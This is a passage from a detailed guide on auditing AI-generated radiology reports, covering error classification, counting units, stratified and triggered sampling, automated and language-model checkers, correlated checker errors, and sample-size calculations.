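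Old and new results are hard to compare. In the Canadian scheme that O'Keeffe and colleagues ran, the "clinically significant" discrepancies, 0.6% of reports, were those scored 3 or 4. Reviewers chose these scores by how obvious the mistake was, and nobody judged the harm separately. In one of these ten discrepancies, the first reader called a normal part of a kidney a cyst, which might well be a 3a today. The ACR's data dictionary still contains an instruction for scores of "2 – 4", so a hospital that wants to use its old scores as a baseline should check which version of the scale its reviewers used.

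### Why the scale fits software badly

A 2b and a 3b can be equally dangerous for the patient. They differ in how much blame the radiologist deserves, which is fair to consider when colleagues review each other. Blame isn't relevant to software, and a hospital that excuses the software's "understandable" misses may misjudge how safe it is.

The distinction can change which of two sources looks better. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three chest radiologists scored reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing whether one of five AI models or the hospital's own radiologists had written them. Google's MedGemma had a clinically significant miss (2b or 3b) in 27.9% of ratings, against 30.3% for the hospital's radiologists, a difference that could be chance. MedGemma did worse on inexcusable significant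 misses alone (3b), at 16.8% against 13.9%, because the reviewers classed more than half of the radiologists' significant misses as understandable but only 40% of MedGemma's.

Tasks that are hard for a radiologist may also be easy for software, and the reverse. Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, wrote some of the clearest prose in the study, with 88% of ratings good or excellent, but it missed all nine cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung). The diagnoses came from CT, so some cases may have been too small to see on an X-ray. Still, a reviewer used to human colleagues could easily trust a report that reads so well.

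RADPEER also wasn't designed for reports that describe things no one could have seen. Reviewers can use it to score false positives, such as the kidney "cyst", but some models' reports referred to a side view that nobody had taken or an earlier scan the software had never received. Asking whether a competent radiologist would make that mistake doesn't help reviewers score it, and Lim and colleagues scored such statements separately.

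RADPEER is still useful for comparing software with radiologists, as long as the same auditors score both. When they did, AIRead, a commercial Korean product, got a 3b in 5.3% of ratings, compared with 13.9% for radiologists. A hospital that instead compared AIRead's 5.3% with the 0.6% from the Canadian scheme would conclude that the software was about nine times worse than radiologists.

That result may make AIRead look better than it is, though. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, trainees wrote many of them, and a doctors' strike had overloaded the specialists who wrote the rest. Two of the study's five authors work for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

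### Recording the type of error and its severity

For software, an audit form should have one field for what went wrong and another for how much it matters. Six types cover most of what an auditor will find:

- **Missed finding:** the report leaves out a visible pneumothorax, or states that there isn't one.
- **Invented finding:** the report describes pneumonia in a clear lung.
- **Wrong side or site:** fluid around the left lung appears in the report as fluid around the right.
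- **Wrong severity:** the report calls a large collection of fluid small.
- **False comparison:** the report describes the fluid as unchanged when it has grown, or when no earlier scan exists.
- **Omitted urgent communication:** the report names a misplaced feeding tube, but nobody alerts the ward.

Published studies use shorter lists. Huang and colleagues, who studied drafting software at Northwestern Medicine, had reviewers record omissions, extraneous content and errors of context. The more detailed list is worth the extra effort because different errors can need different remedies. A false comparison may mean that the software never received the earlier scan, which the hospital can fix itself. Repeatedly missing the same finding is a problem for the developer to fix, and an omitted alert may have nothing to do with the model.

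The form needs a rule against double counting. Software that misses a pneumothorax also fails to warn anyone about it, but auditors should record only the missed finding. The last error type, failure to warn, is for urgent findings the report does contain. Auditors need the hospital's log of calls and alerts to score it, since the report may not show whether anyone rang the ward.

"Hallucination" is too vague to use as an error type. Lim and colleagues defined it as information that could not have come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a measurement or a reference to an earlier scan. By this definition, only 0.3% of the ratings of AIRead's reports recorded a hallucination. But AIRead's reports mentioned a lung opacity (a hazy or dense area) in 65 of 221 patients whose CT showed none. Most readers would call at least some of these false findings hallucinations, and they could lead to unnecessary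 treatment.

The definition can also penalise software for the way a study used it. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 had the highest rate, at 17.4%. Microsoft built it to use earlier images and reports, but the team gave it neither. With them, it might have made fewer false comparisons.

Severity needs an exact definition too. At Northwestern, a finding was critical if misreporting it would change the patient's immediate management. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test, in which reviewers marked an error as critical if it concerned something the clinician needed to know and might endanger the patient or lead to mistakes in care. A missed lung nodule would rarely change immediate management, so the Northwestern reviewers could have called it noncritical. It would be critical on the broader test because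 it could be an early cancer.

If auditors count errors that were likely to change treatment or outcome, they will include the nodule. A second mark for errors that need action the same day would distinguish the pneumothorax from the nodule. Auditors should grade each error in the context of the patient. Reporting a healed rib fracture on the wrong side is usually harmless, but reporting fluid on the wrong side could lead a doctor to insert a needle into the wrong side of the chest. The grade should be the same even if another doctor caught the error in time, because a similar error may not be caught in the next patient.

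### One report, three error rates

The hospital also has to decide what to count. Take an invented chest X-ray of a woman with chest pain. After adjudication, the auditors agree that it shows a small left pneumothorax, a moderately enlarged heart that has grown since last year, a calcified aorta and a healed fracture of a left rib. They see no consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), no fluid around the lungs and no mass, and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, is normal. The software wrote:

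> The heart is mildly enlarged, unchanged since last year. No consolidation, pleural effusion or mass. The aorta is calcified. Healed right rib fracture. The mediastinum is normal.

The report contains four errors. Its first sentence gives the wrong severity and makes a false comparison. The report also puts the rib fracture on the wrong side and omits the pneumothorax. The woman's doctors are already treating her for heart failure, so the auditors class only the missed pneumothorax as clinically significant.

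| What the auditors count | Total | With any error | With a clinically significant error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Findings | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Sentences | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0 (0%) |

The sentence count leaves out the only dangerous error, because no sentence mentions the pneumothorax. If the software had added "No pneumothorax", three of six sentences would be wrong, one of them seriously, but the patient would be in the same danger.

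Sentence and finding error rates also fall when software writes more. If the report had five more correct sentences, each about a normal structure, the sentence error rate would drop from 40% to 20% and the finding error rate from 37.5% to 23%. This matters in practice because the models that Lim and colleagues tested wrote reports of very different lengths. AIRead's median report had 10 words and MedGemma's had 275.

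Finding-level scoring is the most useful for improving the software, because it can show that a product detects fluid well but nodules poorly. But the hospital has to set the list of findings in advance. If the auditors in the example counted only the four abnormal findings, the error rate would be 75% instead of 37.5%.

The whole-report rate is the best headline figure because clinicians act on the whole report, extra sentences about normal structures can't dilute the rate, and the hospital draws its sample one report at a time. But a report with one small slip counts the same as a report with six, so the rate should always come with a severity grade. Auditors can collect all three measures in one reading if they mark each error against its sentence and finding, and list omissions separately.

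### The same problem in a real study

Sharma and colleagues' study of MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, shows how much the unit matters. Nine radiologists, including three trainees, reviewed the original radiologist's report and an unedited AI report for each of 600 X-rays. Three of the nine scored each report without knowing whether a radiologist or the AI had written it. They could correct a sentence or add a missing one, but were told to leave style alone.

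| | AI-generated | Radiologist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences acceptable as written | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports needing no change | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with at least one faulty sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with a critical error, after consensus review | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The model was almost as good as the radiologists when scored by sentence, but about five percentage points worse when scored by report, mostly because of omissions. The sentence scores alone would not show its main weakness.

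Reviewers often disagreed, so the three most senior radiologists looked again at every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. This consensus review could only lower the critical error rates, and it lowered them for both the AI reports and the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports went from having about 1.5 times as many critical errors as the radiologists' reports to about 2.6 times as many. Counting doubtful errors had made the two look more alike than they were. The final percentages come from few cases, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

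The abstract calls the original critical error rates "comparable", although the difference was statistically significant. Microsoft and Mayo staff built the model and also ran the study. Half of the X-rays came from a set the team had chosen for its tubes and catheters, including rare and misplaced ones, so the overall error rates don't predict the rate in the hospital's routine work.

### Equal acceptability, different errors

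Some studies ask radiologists whether they would accept a report instead of counting its errors. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers the best-known example, a 2025 study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Seven chest radiologists judged unedited reports from KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. Under the standard criterion, which allowed minor revision, they accepted 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports. Under the stringent criterion, which allowed no revision, they accepted 66.8% and 75.7%, respectively.

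The X-rays came from intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public outpatient dataset. According to ReachMD, the comparison with radiologists left out intensive care, where X-rays are often difficult.

The AI reports and the radiologists' reports scored nearly the same on the standard criterion, but their errors were very different. The AI reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with an abnormality that needed referral, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports correctly cleared only 81% of the X-rays without such an abnormality, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports.

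Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have such an abnormality. At these rates, the software would miss about 38 of them and raise 152 false alarms, while the radiologists would miss about 81 and raise 51 false alarms. Which is better depends on how the hospital uses the reports. If a radiologist reads every draft, the false alarms take time to rule out, but the extra detections may be worth it. If the reports go straight to a clinic with few CT scanners, 152 false alarms could overwhelm it. An acceptability score can't help with this decision. Most of the seven radiologists said the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

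Acceptability also depends heavily on the reviewers and the images. In another study of KARA-CXR, covered in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, reviewers accepted only 54.6% of AI reports at first and 60.2% by the end. That study used 756 public X-rays, different readers, and perhaps an earlier version of the software. A vendor's acceptability figure is therefore weak evidence of how a hospital's own auditors would judge the product.

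### Why addenda can't replace an audit

A hospital might hope to count corrections instead of scoring errors, since every reporting system already logs addenda and they are easy to count. At Northwestern, the addendum rate was 0.14% with AI drafts and 0.13% without, and blinded peer review of signed reports found no difference either.

The peer review is the stronger evidence because reviewers looked for errors whether or not anyone had complained. They rated each report on a four-point scale: disagreement with most of the report, disagreement with a critical finding, disagreement only with noncritical findings, or no disagreement. This scale is a better model for a software audit than RADPEER because it prioritizes harm and leaves out how forgivable the mistake was.

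Most errors probably never get an addendum, because nobody notices them. After consensus, Mayo reviewers found critical errors in 1.2% of their colleagues' reports. At that rate, Northwestern's 11,980 signed reports would contain about 140 critical errors, whereas radiologists corrected 16. The hospitals differ, so this is only an illustration, but an addendum rate could easily be a tenth of the true error rate.

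The addendum figures are weak evidence even for comparing the two groups. With 17 corrections in one group and 16 in the other, the true rate could have halved or doubled without the difference showing in these counts. A change in the rate would also be hard to interpret, because addenda could fall while errors rose if radiologists trusted the drafts more and looked less closely at old reports.

Addenda also don't record errors that radiologists fix before signing. Northwestern has figures on this for one finding. For about eleven weeks, it ran a system in the background that searched the AI drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention. The signed reports for 97,651 X-rays contained 33 such pneumothoraces that had led to a call to the clinical team, and the system had flagged 24 of them (72.7%).

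The radiologists had described eight of the other nine as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. None of the nine would appear in an addendum count, because the signed reports already mentioned the pneumothorax. If the hospital had released the drafts unread, all nine patients would have had a wrong report.

### Moscow's single score for mammography software

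Moscow's health department has monitored AI products for years and reduces each month's review to one number. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, describe how it works for Celsus, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and fills in a structured report. What the experts audited was therefore mostly image analysis, with little free text. In 2022, one expert radiologist at a time reviewed 80 random mammograms a month and scored each one twice, once for where the marks were and once for what the software concluded:

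| Expert's judgement | Score |
|---|---:|
| The software labelled and interpreted every abnormality correctly | 1 |
| It detected only some of the abnormalities | 0.5 |
| It detected an abnormality that was not there | 0.25 |
| It failed to detect the abnormalities | 0 |

The team averages the location scores (*L*) and the interpretation scores (*I*) over all the mammograms and combines them:

Clinical assessment score = (*L* + *I*) / 2 × 100%

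Very different months can produce the same score. Suppose the expert gives each mammogram the same score for location and interpretation. If the software gets 77 right and misses the abnormalities on three, the score is 77/80, or 96.25%. If it gets 76 right and raises four false alarms, the score is (76 + 4 × 0.25)/80, which is also 96.25%. The score is the same again if the software detects only some of the abnormalities on six mammograms and gets the other 74 right. The first month might include three women with undetected cancer and the second four women who had an unnecessary follow-up, and a hospital would want to respond differently to each.

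The paper is also inconsistent about the lowest score. In the table, 0 means a false negative and 0.25 means a false positive, but in the text 0 means a false positive. The table is probably right, since it defines all four scores and ranks a miss as worse than a false alarm. An expert who followed the text would have scored the two errors differently, and readers couldn't tell from the published average whether this happened.

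Normal cases can also inflate the score. In the monitored sample, 932 of the 1,083 mammograms in categories 1 to 5 of the standard breast imaging scale were in the two lowest categories, normal or benign. If the experts expected marks only on the other 151, a program that never marked anything would score about 86%. For comparison, the average clinical score for Celsus rose from 63.4 to 72.0. The experts may have expected the software to mark benign changes too, in which case a program that marked nothing would score lower. But the score is a poor measure of safety because it might reward a program for marking nothing.

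A single number also makes changes hard to explain. The score dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of expert. But the developer had also updated the software in month 15. Separate counts of misses and false alarms might have helped show whether the new expert was stricter or the software had become worse. The team treats the monitoring results as recommendations, which seems wise. A hospital that wants a single score can calculate one, provided it publishes the counts and weights beside it.

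### What automated metrics can add

Some newer metrics measure more than shared words. RadFact, which Sharma and colleagues used, has a language model split the AI-generated report and a radiologist's report into single claims, then checks how many claims in each report the other supports. Unsupported claims in the AI report may be inventions, and those in the radiologist's report may be things the AI report left out. The score from an older measure such as ROUGE-L, which looks for matching sequences of words, would barely change if "left" became "right".

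RadFact scores should not be read as accuracy. Two correct reports can mention different things, and RadFact counts a true statement as unsupported if the radiologist's report leaves it out. On a public set of chest X-rays, the radiologists' reports supported 61.0% of MAIRA-X's claims, and MAIRA-X's reports supported 55.1% of theirs. The model's unsupported claims were not necessarily wrong. Mayo reviewers faulted fewer than 3% of its sentences on their own hospital's X-rays, though that result comes from a different dataset as well as a different measure.

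The main advantage of these metrics is scale. Sharma and colleagues ran automated scoring on 40,000 test X-rays, while their radiologists reviewed 600. They also built a separate metric for tubes and catheters, which checks the type, the position and any change since the last scan. With it, they found that MAIRA-X was weak at recognising misplaced devices, which made up only 8.4% of the devices in the Mayo reports. An audit of a few hundred random cases might include too few misplaced devices to reveal this weakness.

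Automated scoring tools are more trustworthy when the reference doesn't come from another report, because a model then gets no credit for repeating a radiologist's mistake. Lim and colleagues used a program to extract the findings from each report and compared them with what radiologists saw on the patient's CT scan from the same day. None of the five models had reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, a scatter of tiny spots that can indicate tuberculosis. Some of these misses were unavoidable because X-rays often don't show such nodules. The extraction program can also misread a report.

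A hospital can also use a language model to sort the errors its auditors have found. Sharma and colleagues used GPT for this, and it classed 67% of the errors in AI reports as errors about disease and 31% as errors about tubes and catheters. For the radiologists' reports, the figures were 59% and 38%. An auditor should check a sample of the sorting, but a sorting mistake still leaves the error on record, in the wrong category.

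For routine monitoring, the hospital could score every draft against its signed report and look into any sudden fall in the scores. The scores will be too high, because a radiologist who edits a draft usually keeps much of its wording, including errors they didn't notice. When drafts are released autonomously, there is no signed report to compare with, so these metrics can only be used on cases that a radiologist has read independently.

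## Choosing which reports to audit

A hospital that releases 10,000 AI-generated reports a month can usually afford to have remote radiologists re-read only a few hundred. Most audits need both a random sample, to estimate the error rate across all 10,000, and a triggered sample, which finds more errors per hour.

### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every report has the same chance of selection. The hospital has to list every report from the period, because the estimate covers only the reports on the list. A computer then draws from the list using random numbers. Taking the first 300 reports of the month instead would miss a fault that began in the second week, and taking whichever 300 are easiest to export may leave out a whole site.

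Auditing a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but finds few errors. When 1% of reports contain a clinically significant error, auditors have to read about 100 reports to find one. They can easily miss a rare type of error. If 20 of 10,000 reports overlook a collapsed lung, a random sample of 300 has a better than even chance of including none of them. A larger sample helps, but auditors have to read many more reports as the error gets rarer.

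### Stratified samples and weighting

In a stratified sample, the hospital divides the reports into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can sample a larger share of a small or worrying group. A report's chance of selection then depends on its group, but the hospital knows that chance and can correct for it.

The invented figures below show the correction. A hospital has 10,000 reports and expects errors to be more common in 1,000 of them, perhaps because they come from intensive care. It audits 300 of those 1,000 and 300 of the other 9,000.

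| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports released | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports audited | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Errors found | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Error rate in the group | 1% | 10% | |
| Estimated errors among all reports | 90 | 100 | 190 |

Dividing 33 errors by 600 audited reports gives 5.5%, which is far too high. High-risk reports make up half of the sample but only a tenth of what the hospital released. To correct this, the hospital multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all reports:

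(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.9%

The margin of error uses the same shares, squared:

Standard error = √(0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 300 + 0.1² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.55 percentage points

The approximate 95% interval is 0.8% to 3.0%, or 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It is rough because it depends heavily on the three errors in the low-risk group. Each low-risk report in the sample stands for 30 others, so one more error there would raise the estimate by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.03 percentage points for one more high-risk error.

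A simple random sample of 600 reports would have given an interval of about the same width, but the radiologists would probably have found about 11 errors instead of 33. The sample would also have included only about 60 high-risk reports, too few for a useful estimate of that group's error rate. If the hospital cares mainly about the overall rate, it should audit more low-risk reports and fewer high-risk ones. Auditing 450 low-risk and 150 high-risk reports would narrow the interval slightly, to between 0.9% and 2.9%.

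The label "low-risk" can mislead, too. Nearly half of the estimated errors are in that group, simply because it is so large.

### Which strata to use

The release route should nearly always be one of the strata. A hospital that releases some reports without a radiologist's signature and others with one needs a separate error rate for each route.

Patient group and body part matter because some images contain many more findings that the software can get wrong. *RadMatch* (2026) describes an automated comparison of reports from ten chest X-ray models with radiologists' reports. The best models made 0.37 significant errors per report on a collection of mostly normal X-rays, and 2.08 on X-rays from emergency and inpatient care. Much of the difference arises because the sicker patients had more significant findings, about 2.9 per report compared with 0.65. A hospital that opened a new emergency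 department could therefore see its overall error rate rise without any change in the software.

Sampling reports separately by site and scanner is useful when the equipment or the patients differ. Portable X-ray machines, for example, take bedside images of people too ill to stand, and an AI product may do worse on these images than on standard views.

Reports from a new software version should go in a new stratum from the day it goes live. If the vendor updates the product mid-month, an average over the whole month doesn't describe either version.

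It is better to choose two or three factors for the sampling plan and record the rest with each case, because six factors with three categories each make 729 combinations, most of them with very few reports. If the auditors then notice that most errors come from one scanner, the hospital can draw a new random sample of that scanner's reports to check whether the pattern is real. The hospital also needs to know how many reports are in each stratum to calculate the weights.

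### Triggered audits of human reports

The most common trigger for an audit combines two programs. One checks the image for an abnormality, and the other checks whether the report mentions it. If the image program finds an abnormality that the report doesn't mention, a radiologist reviews the case. All the audits described here checked reports written by radiologists.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran software from Oxipit on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software flagged 5,289 (21.1%). A remote radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these and sent 47 to the hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 35. The misses were 25 lung nodules, six pneumothoraces and four areas of consolidation. The hospitals rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was doubtful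 or because earlier images, which the remote radiologist could not access, showed it was old.

By spending an average of three seconds on each case, the remote radiologist finished in less than five hours and found at least seven confirmed errors per hour. Three seconds is enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but the radiologist may also have dismissed some subtle errors, and the hospitals didn't review the 5,242 rejected cases.

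In one study, software searched 2,573 CT scans from a teleradiology practice for suspicious liver lesions. Doctors had ordered the scans to look for blood clots in the lungs. The software flagged 136 scans, and radiologists confirmed a missed lesion in 13 of them, according to Health Imaging. The radiologists read about ten scans for each missed lesion, compared with an estimated 66 or more without the software. Sarah Thomas, the study's corresponding author, recommends the method for errors that are serious but too rare to find by random selection.

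One product's flags can be much more accurate for some findings than for others. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, tested software on chest X-rays and CT scans at an NHS trust in England. The software's maker sponsored the study. Two senior radiologists reviewed 330 flags, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 63. The share of flags that were real errors (the positive predictive value) ranged from 0% for pneumothorax to 46% for emphysema, and was 9.2% for lung nodules. In 65 of the 109 nodule flags, the text program failed to recognise the radiologist's wording, such as "lesion" or "metastases".

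A narrower trigger produces fewer false alarms. The workflow in *Cross-Check QA* (2023) flagged an urgent CT scan only if the report was negative, the image software was highly confident of a bleed, clot or neck fracture, and the radiologist had not opened the software's result. It flagged 46 of 111,674 scans, and the radiologist had missed a finding in 26 of them. In 85% of these cases, the department corrected the report and documented the communication within 24 hours of signing. But the workflow could not catch errors where the radiologist had looked at the software's result and wrongly overruled it.

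*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* describes a smaller audit of heart CT scans, in which a second reading confirmed a lung clot in 12 of 17 flagged cases. Radiologists had overlooked the clot in ten of those cases. In the other two, the report mentioned it but the text program had missed the mention.

| Human reports audited | Checked | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of flags confirmed |
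|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays, two Dutch hospitals | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 0.7% |
| CT scans, teleradiology practice | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 9.6% |
| Chest X-rays and CT, NHS trust | 13,006 | 330 | 63 | 19.1% |
| Urgent CT, one health system | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 57% |
| Heart CT | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 59% |

### Why flagged cases alone give no error rate

When radiologists review only flagged reports, dividing the confirmed errors by all the reports screened can understate the error rate. Bhatia and colleagues used this calculation to conclude that their radiologists missed far less than the 3–5% usually quoted, but their data can't support that conclusion. The image programs were designed to catch only 50% to 65% of abnormalities, so up to half of the missed findings might never have produced a flag, and nobody read a sample of the unflagged cases. The study also looked for only six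 conditions, whereas the 3–5% covers discrepancies of every kind.

The solution is to treat flagged and unflagged reports as two strata and audit a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the Dutch study, 19,815 X-rays had no flag. If auditors had read a random 400 of them and found two clinically relevant errors, that would suggest about 99 errors among all the unflagged reports and an overall error rate of about 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they would be enough to show that the flags had missed many errors.

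Re-reading only the reports that disagree with the AI cannot reveal errors made by both. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 patients scanned for lung clots. The radiologist's report and the AI were both negative in 2,588 patients and disagreed in 95. Measured against the final diagnosis, radiologists missed 8.4% of the clots and the AI missed 3.2%. If 1% of the 2,588 patients with two negative results actually had a clot, the radiologists' miss rate would rise to about 12% and the AI's would double to nearly 7%.

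Some reports never go through the trigger. The Dutch and NHS studies both excluded chest X-rays taken from the front, including bedside X-rays of very ill patients. A hospital that uses such software needs to add a random sample of the excluded images as another stratum.

### When the report is written by AI

Checking a report against its image works the same way whether a human or an AI wrote the report, but the predictive values published for human reports may not apply to AI reports, because they depend on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches half of all faulty reports and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. About 20% of its flags will be right if 1% of reports are faulty, and about 74% if 10% are. A checker that wastes radiologists' time on human reports could therefore be worthwhile for an AI drafting product that makes errors more often.

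The audits of human reports looked for missed findings, but software also invents findings, so the trigger for an audit has to catch both kinds of error. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker that does this for nine diseases. An image classifier gives each disease a score, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. It flags a mismatch when a disease has a high score but the report doesn't confirm it, or a low score but the report does.

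To test the checker, the team paired real reports with scores from other patients, so that it couldn't succeed by looking at only the report or only the scores. The checker judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based program. This result measures how well the checker compares a report with the scores, not how well it finds medical errors. Since the scores can also be wrong, a clinician has to review every flag.

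A checker that covers only nine diseases would also fail to flag a report that omits a feeding tube. Radiologists who reviewed AI-written chest X-ray reports for *TransXplainRRG* (2026) found that the model often mentioned some of a patient's tubes and lines but left out others.

Another kind of trigger uses the reporting model to check its own reports. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) had a model write one report on a chest X-ray, then several more with a setting that makes its output more varied. The method flagged a sentence as a likely invention if few of the other versions supported it. With the model MedVersa, it caught 28% of invented sentences, and 73% of its flags were right. It also flagged 57 of 208 whole reports. These averaged 4.2 invented sentences each, but the 151 accepted reports still averaged 1.9, so they contained more than half of the inventions.

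The counts are approximate because GPT-4 did the scoring and agreed with clinicians on only 84% of sentences. The method also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, because all the versions agree, and findings that the model never mentions, because there is nothing to flag.

### Checkers that share the writer's weaknesses

Two separate programs can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a drafting program misses 100 lung nodules in a month. A checker that misses one nodule in five, independently of the drafting program, would flag 80 of them. If the checker had been trained on similar images and tended to miss the same faint nodules, it might flag only 20. The hospital could easily mistake the short list of flags for a sign that the reports were good.

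This could happen with products already on the market. Topff and colleagues note that another team tested the same Oxipit algorithm in a version that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously. If a hospital used one version to release reports and the other to audit them, both would miss any abnormality that the algorithm couldn't detect. Buying the auditing software from another company helps, but the two programs can still miss the same abnormalities. In Moscow, a second program missed all 53 cases that the first had missed.

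General language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Models used as judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

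*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Using a panel of models doesn't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that judges with the same blind spot provide less evidence than their number suggests. None of this work tested models on reading X-rays, so the percentages don't apply directly. But radiology models commonly share training data too. Both report-writing models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained on the same public collection of chest X-rays.

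A hospital can measure the overlap for its own pair of products. It takes the errors that auditors found in a random sample of reports and counts how many the checker flags. The sample must be random, because a checker will do well on errors that it found itself.

### Language models that check the text

Some checkers use only the report. In 2026, Shen, Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports by radiologists in China before senior review (*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*). It flagged 207 reports, and senior radiologists found true errors in 117, a positive predictive value of 56.5%. Omission was the most common type, with 56 cases. Because the model had no images, an omission here meant that the impression left out something mentioned in the findings section.

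Other reports produce many more false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, checked 1,000 human-written reports from a public hospital archive. With a single prompt, the model flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 contained a true error. The team then split the work into three steps. One model removed headings and administrative text, a stronger one listed possible errors, and a further prompt checked each error against the whole report. This reduced the number of reports needing human review to 88, of which 14 contained a true error, and raised the share of flagged reports with a true error from 6.3% to 15.9%.

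The two studies differ mainly in how common errors were. The checker in China found errors, including spelling mistakes, in almost 15% of the reports, compared with 1.4% in the archive. When 1% of reports are wrong, even a checker that passes 90% of correct reports will raise about ten false alarms for every incorrect report.

The 14 errors don't give an error rate for the archive, because nobody read the unflagged reports. The team also took 250 reports each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, so any overall estimate would need weighting. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the system flagged 90 of 638 CT reports. Radiologists reviewed 41 flagged reports and four unflagged ones, but four is too few to estimate how many errors the system missed.

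Text checkers are useful for AI-generated reports when an error can be detected from the text alone, such as a fracture reported on different sides in the findings and the impression, or a uterus described in a man's report. They can also compare two versions of the same report. This would have helped in *TransXplainRRG*, where a language model that polished the wording sometimes changed how certain a finding sounded.

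A text checker without access to the images cannot find a missed tumour, because a report that never mentions the tumour can still be internally consistent. Some of the errors that text checkers find in human reports are also typing slips, which are likely to be rarer in text written by software.

Giving the checker the images should help, but general-purpose models used them poorly in a recent test. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, showed three models abdominal CT scans with a trainee's report and a proposed change to it. The models had to decide whether the images supported the change fully, partly or not at all. They were right 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and how many images it received. Always answering "fully" would have scored 48%. The models correctly judged how serious the discrepancy was 46% to 56% of the time. The test used only 30 examinations,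 and newer models may do better, but a hospital should test such a checker on confirmed errors from its own reports before letting it decide which reports a radiologist reads.

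## How many reports an audit needs to detect a given error rate

The number of reports an audit needs depends on what the hospital wants to learn. Eighty reports are enough to notice that software is wrong one time in ten, but auditors may have to read 3,000 to see one example of a rare fault. In the calculations below, the error rate is the share of reports with at least one clinically significant error. The formulas assume a simple random sample, and a stratified sample needs a separate calculation for each stratum. They also assume that auditors catch every error, so a real audit needs somewhat more reports.

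### Seeing a rare error at least once

Suppose one report in 1,000 misses a collapsed lung. The chance that a randomly chosen report is free of this error is 0.999, the chance that two reports are both free of it is 0.999², and so on. For an error rate *p* and a sample of *n* reports:

Chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a hospital releases 10,000 reports a month and 0.1% of them contain a particular error, about ten patients a month receive a report with that error. An audit of 5% of the reports covers 500. The chance that none of the 500 contains the error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so in most months the auditors would not see it.

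To find the sample size for a chosen chance *C* of seeing the error, the hospital rearranges the formula:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 0.1% of reports contain an error, auditors need ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 reports, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives almost the same answer when errors are rare. Experts found abnormalities in 0.13% of the chest X-rays that Moscow's software passed as normal. Auditors would need to check about 2,300 of those results for a 95% chance of seeing a miss, and a monthly sample of 80 would include one in about one month out of ten.

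The formula treats the month's reports as a sample of everything the software writes. If the hospital cares only about these 10,000 reports, and exactly ten are wrong, auditing about 2,600 is enough, because that is a noticeable share of the batch. The reduction in sample size is negligible when the sample is a small share of the total.

A hospital can also reach 3,000 by pooling six months of audits at 500 reports a month, provided the software and the patients stay much the same, but it may learn of the fault six months late.

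### Putting an upper limit on the error rate

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

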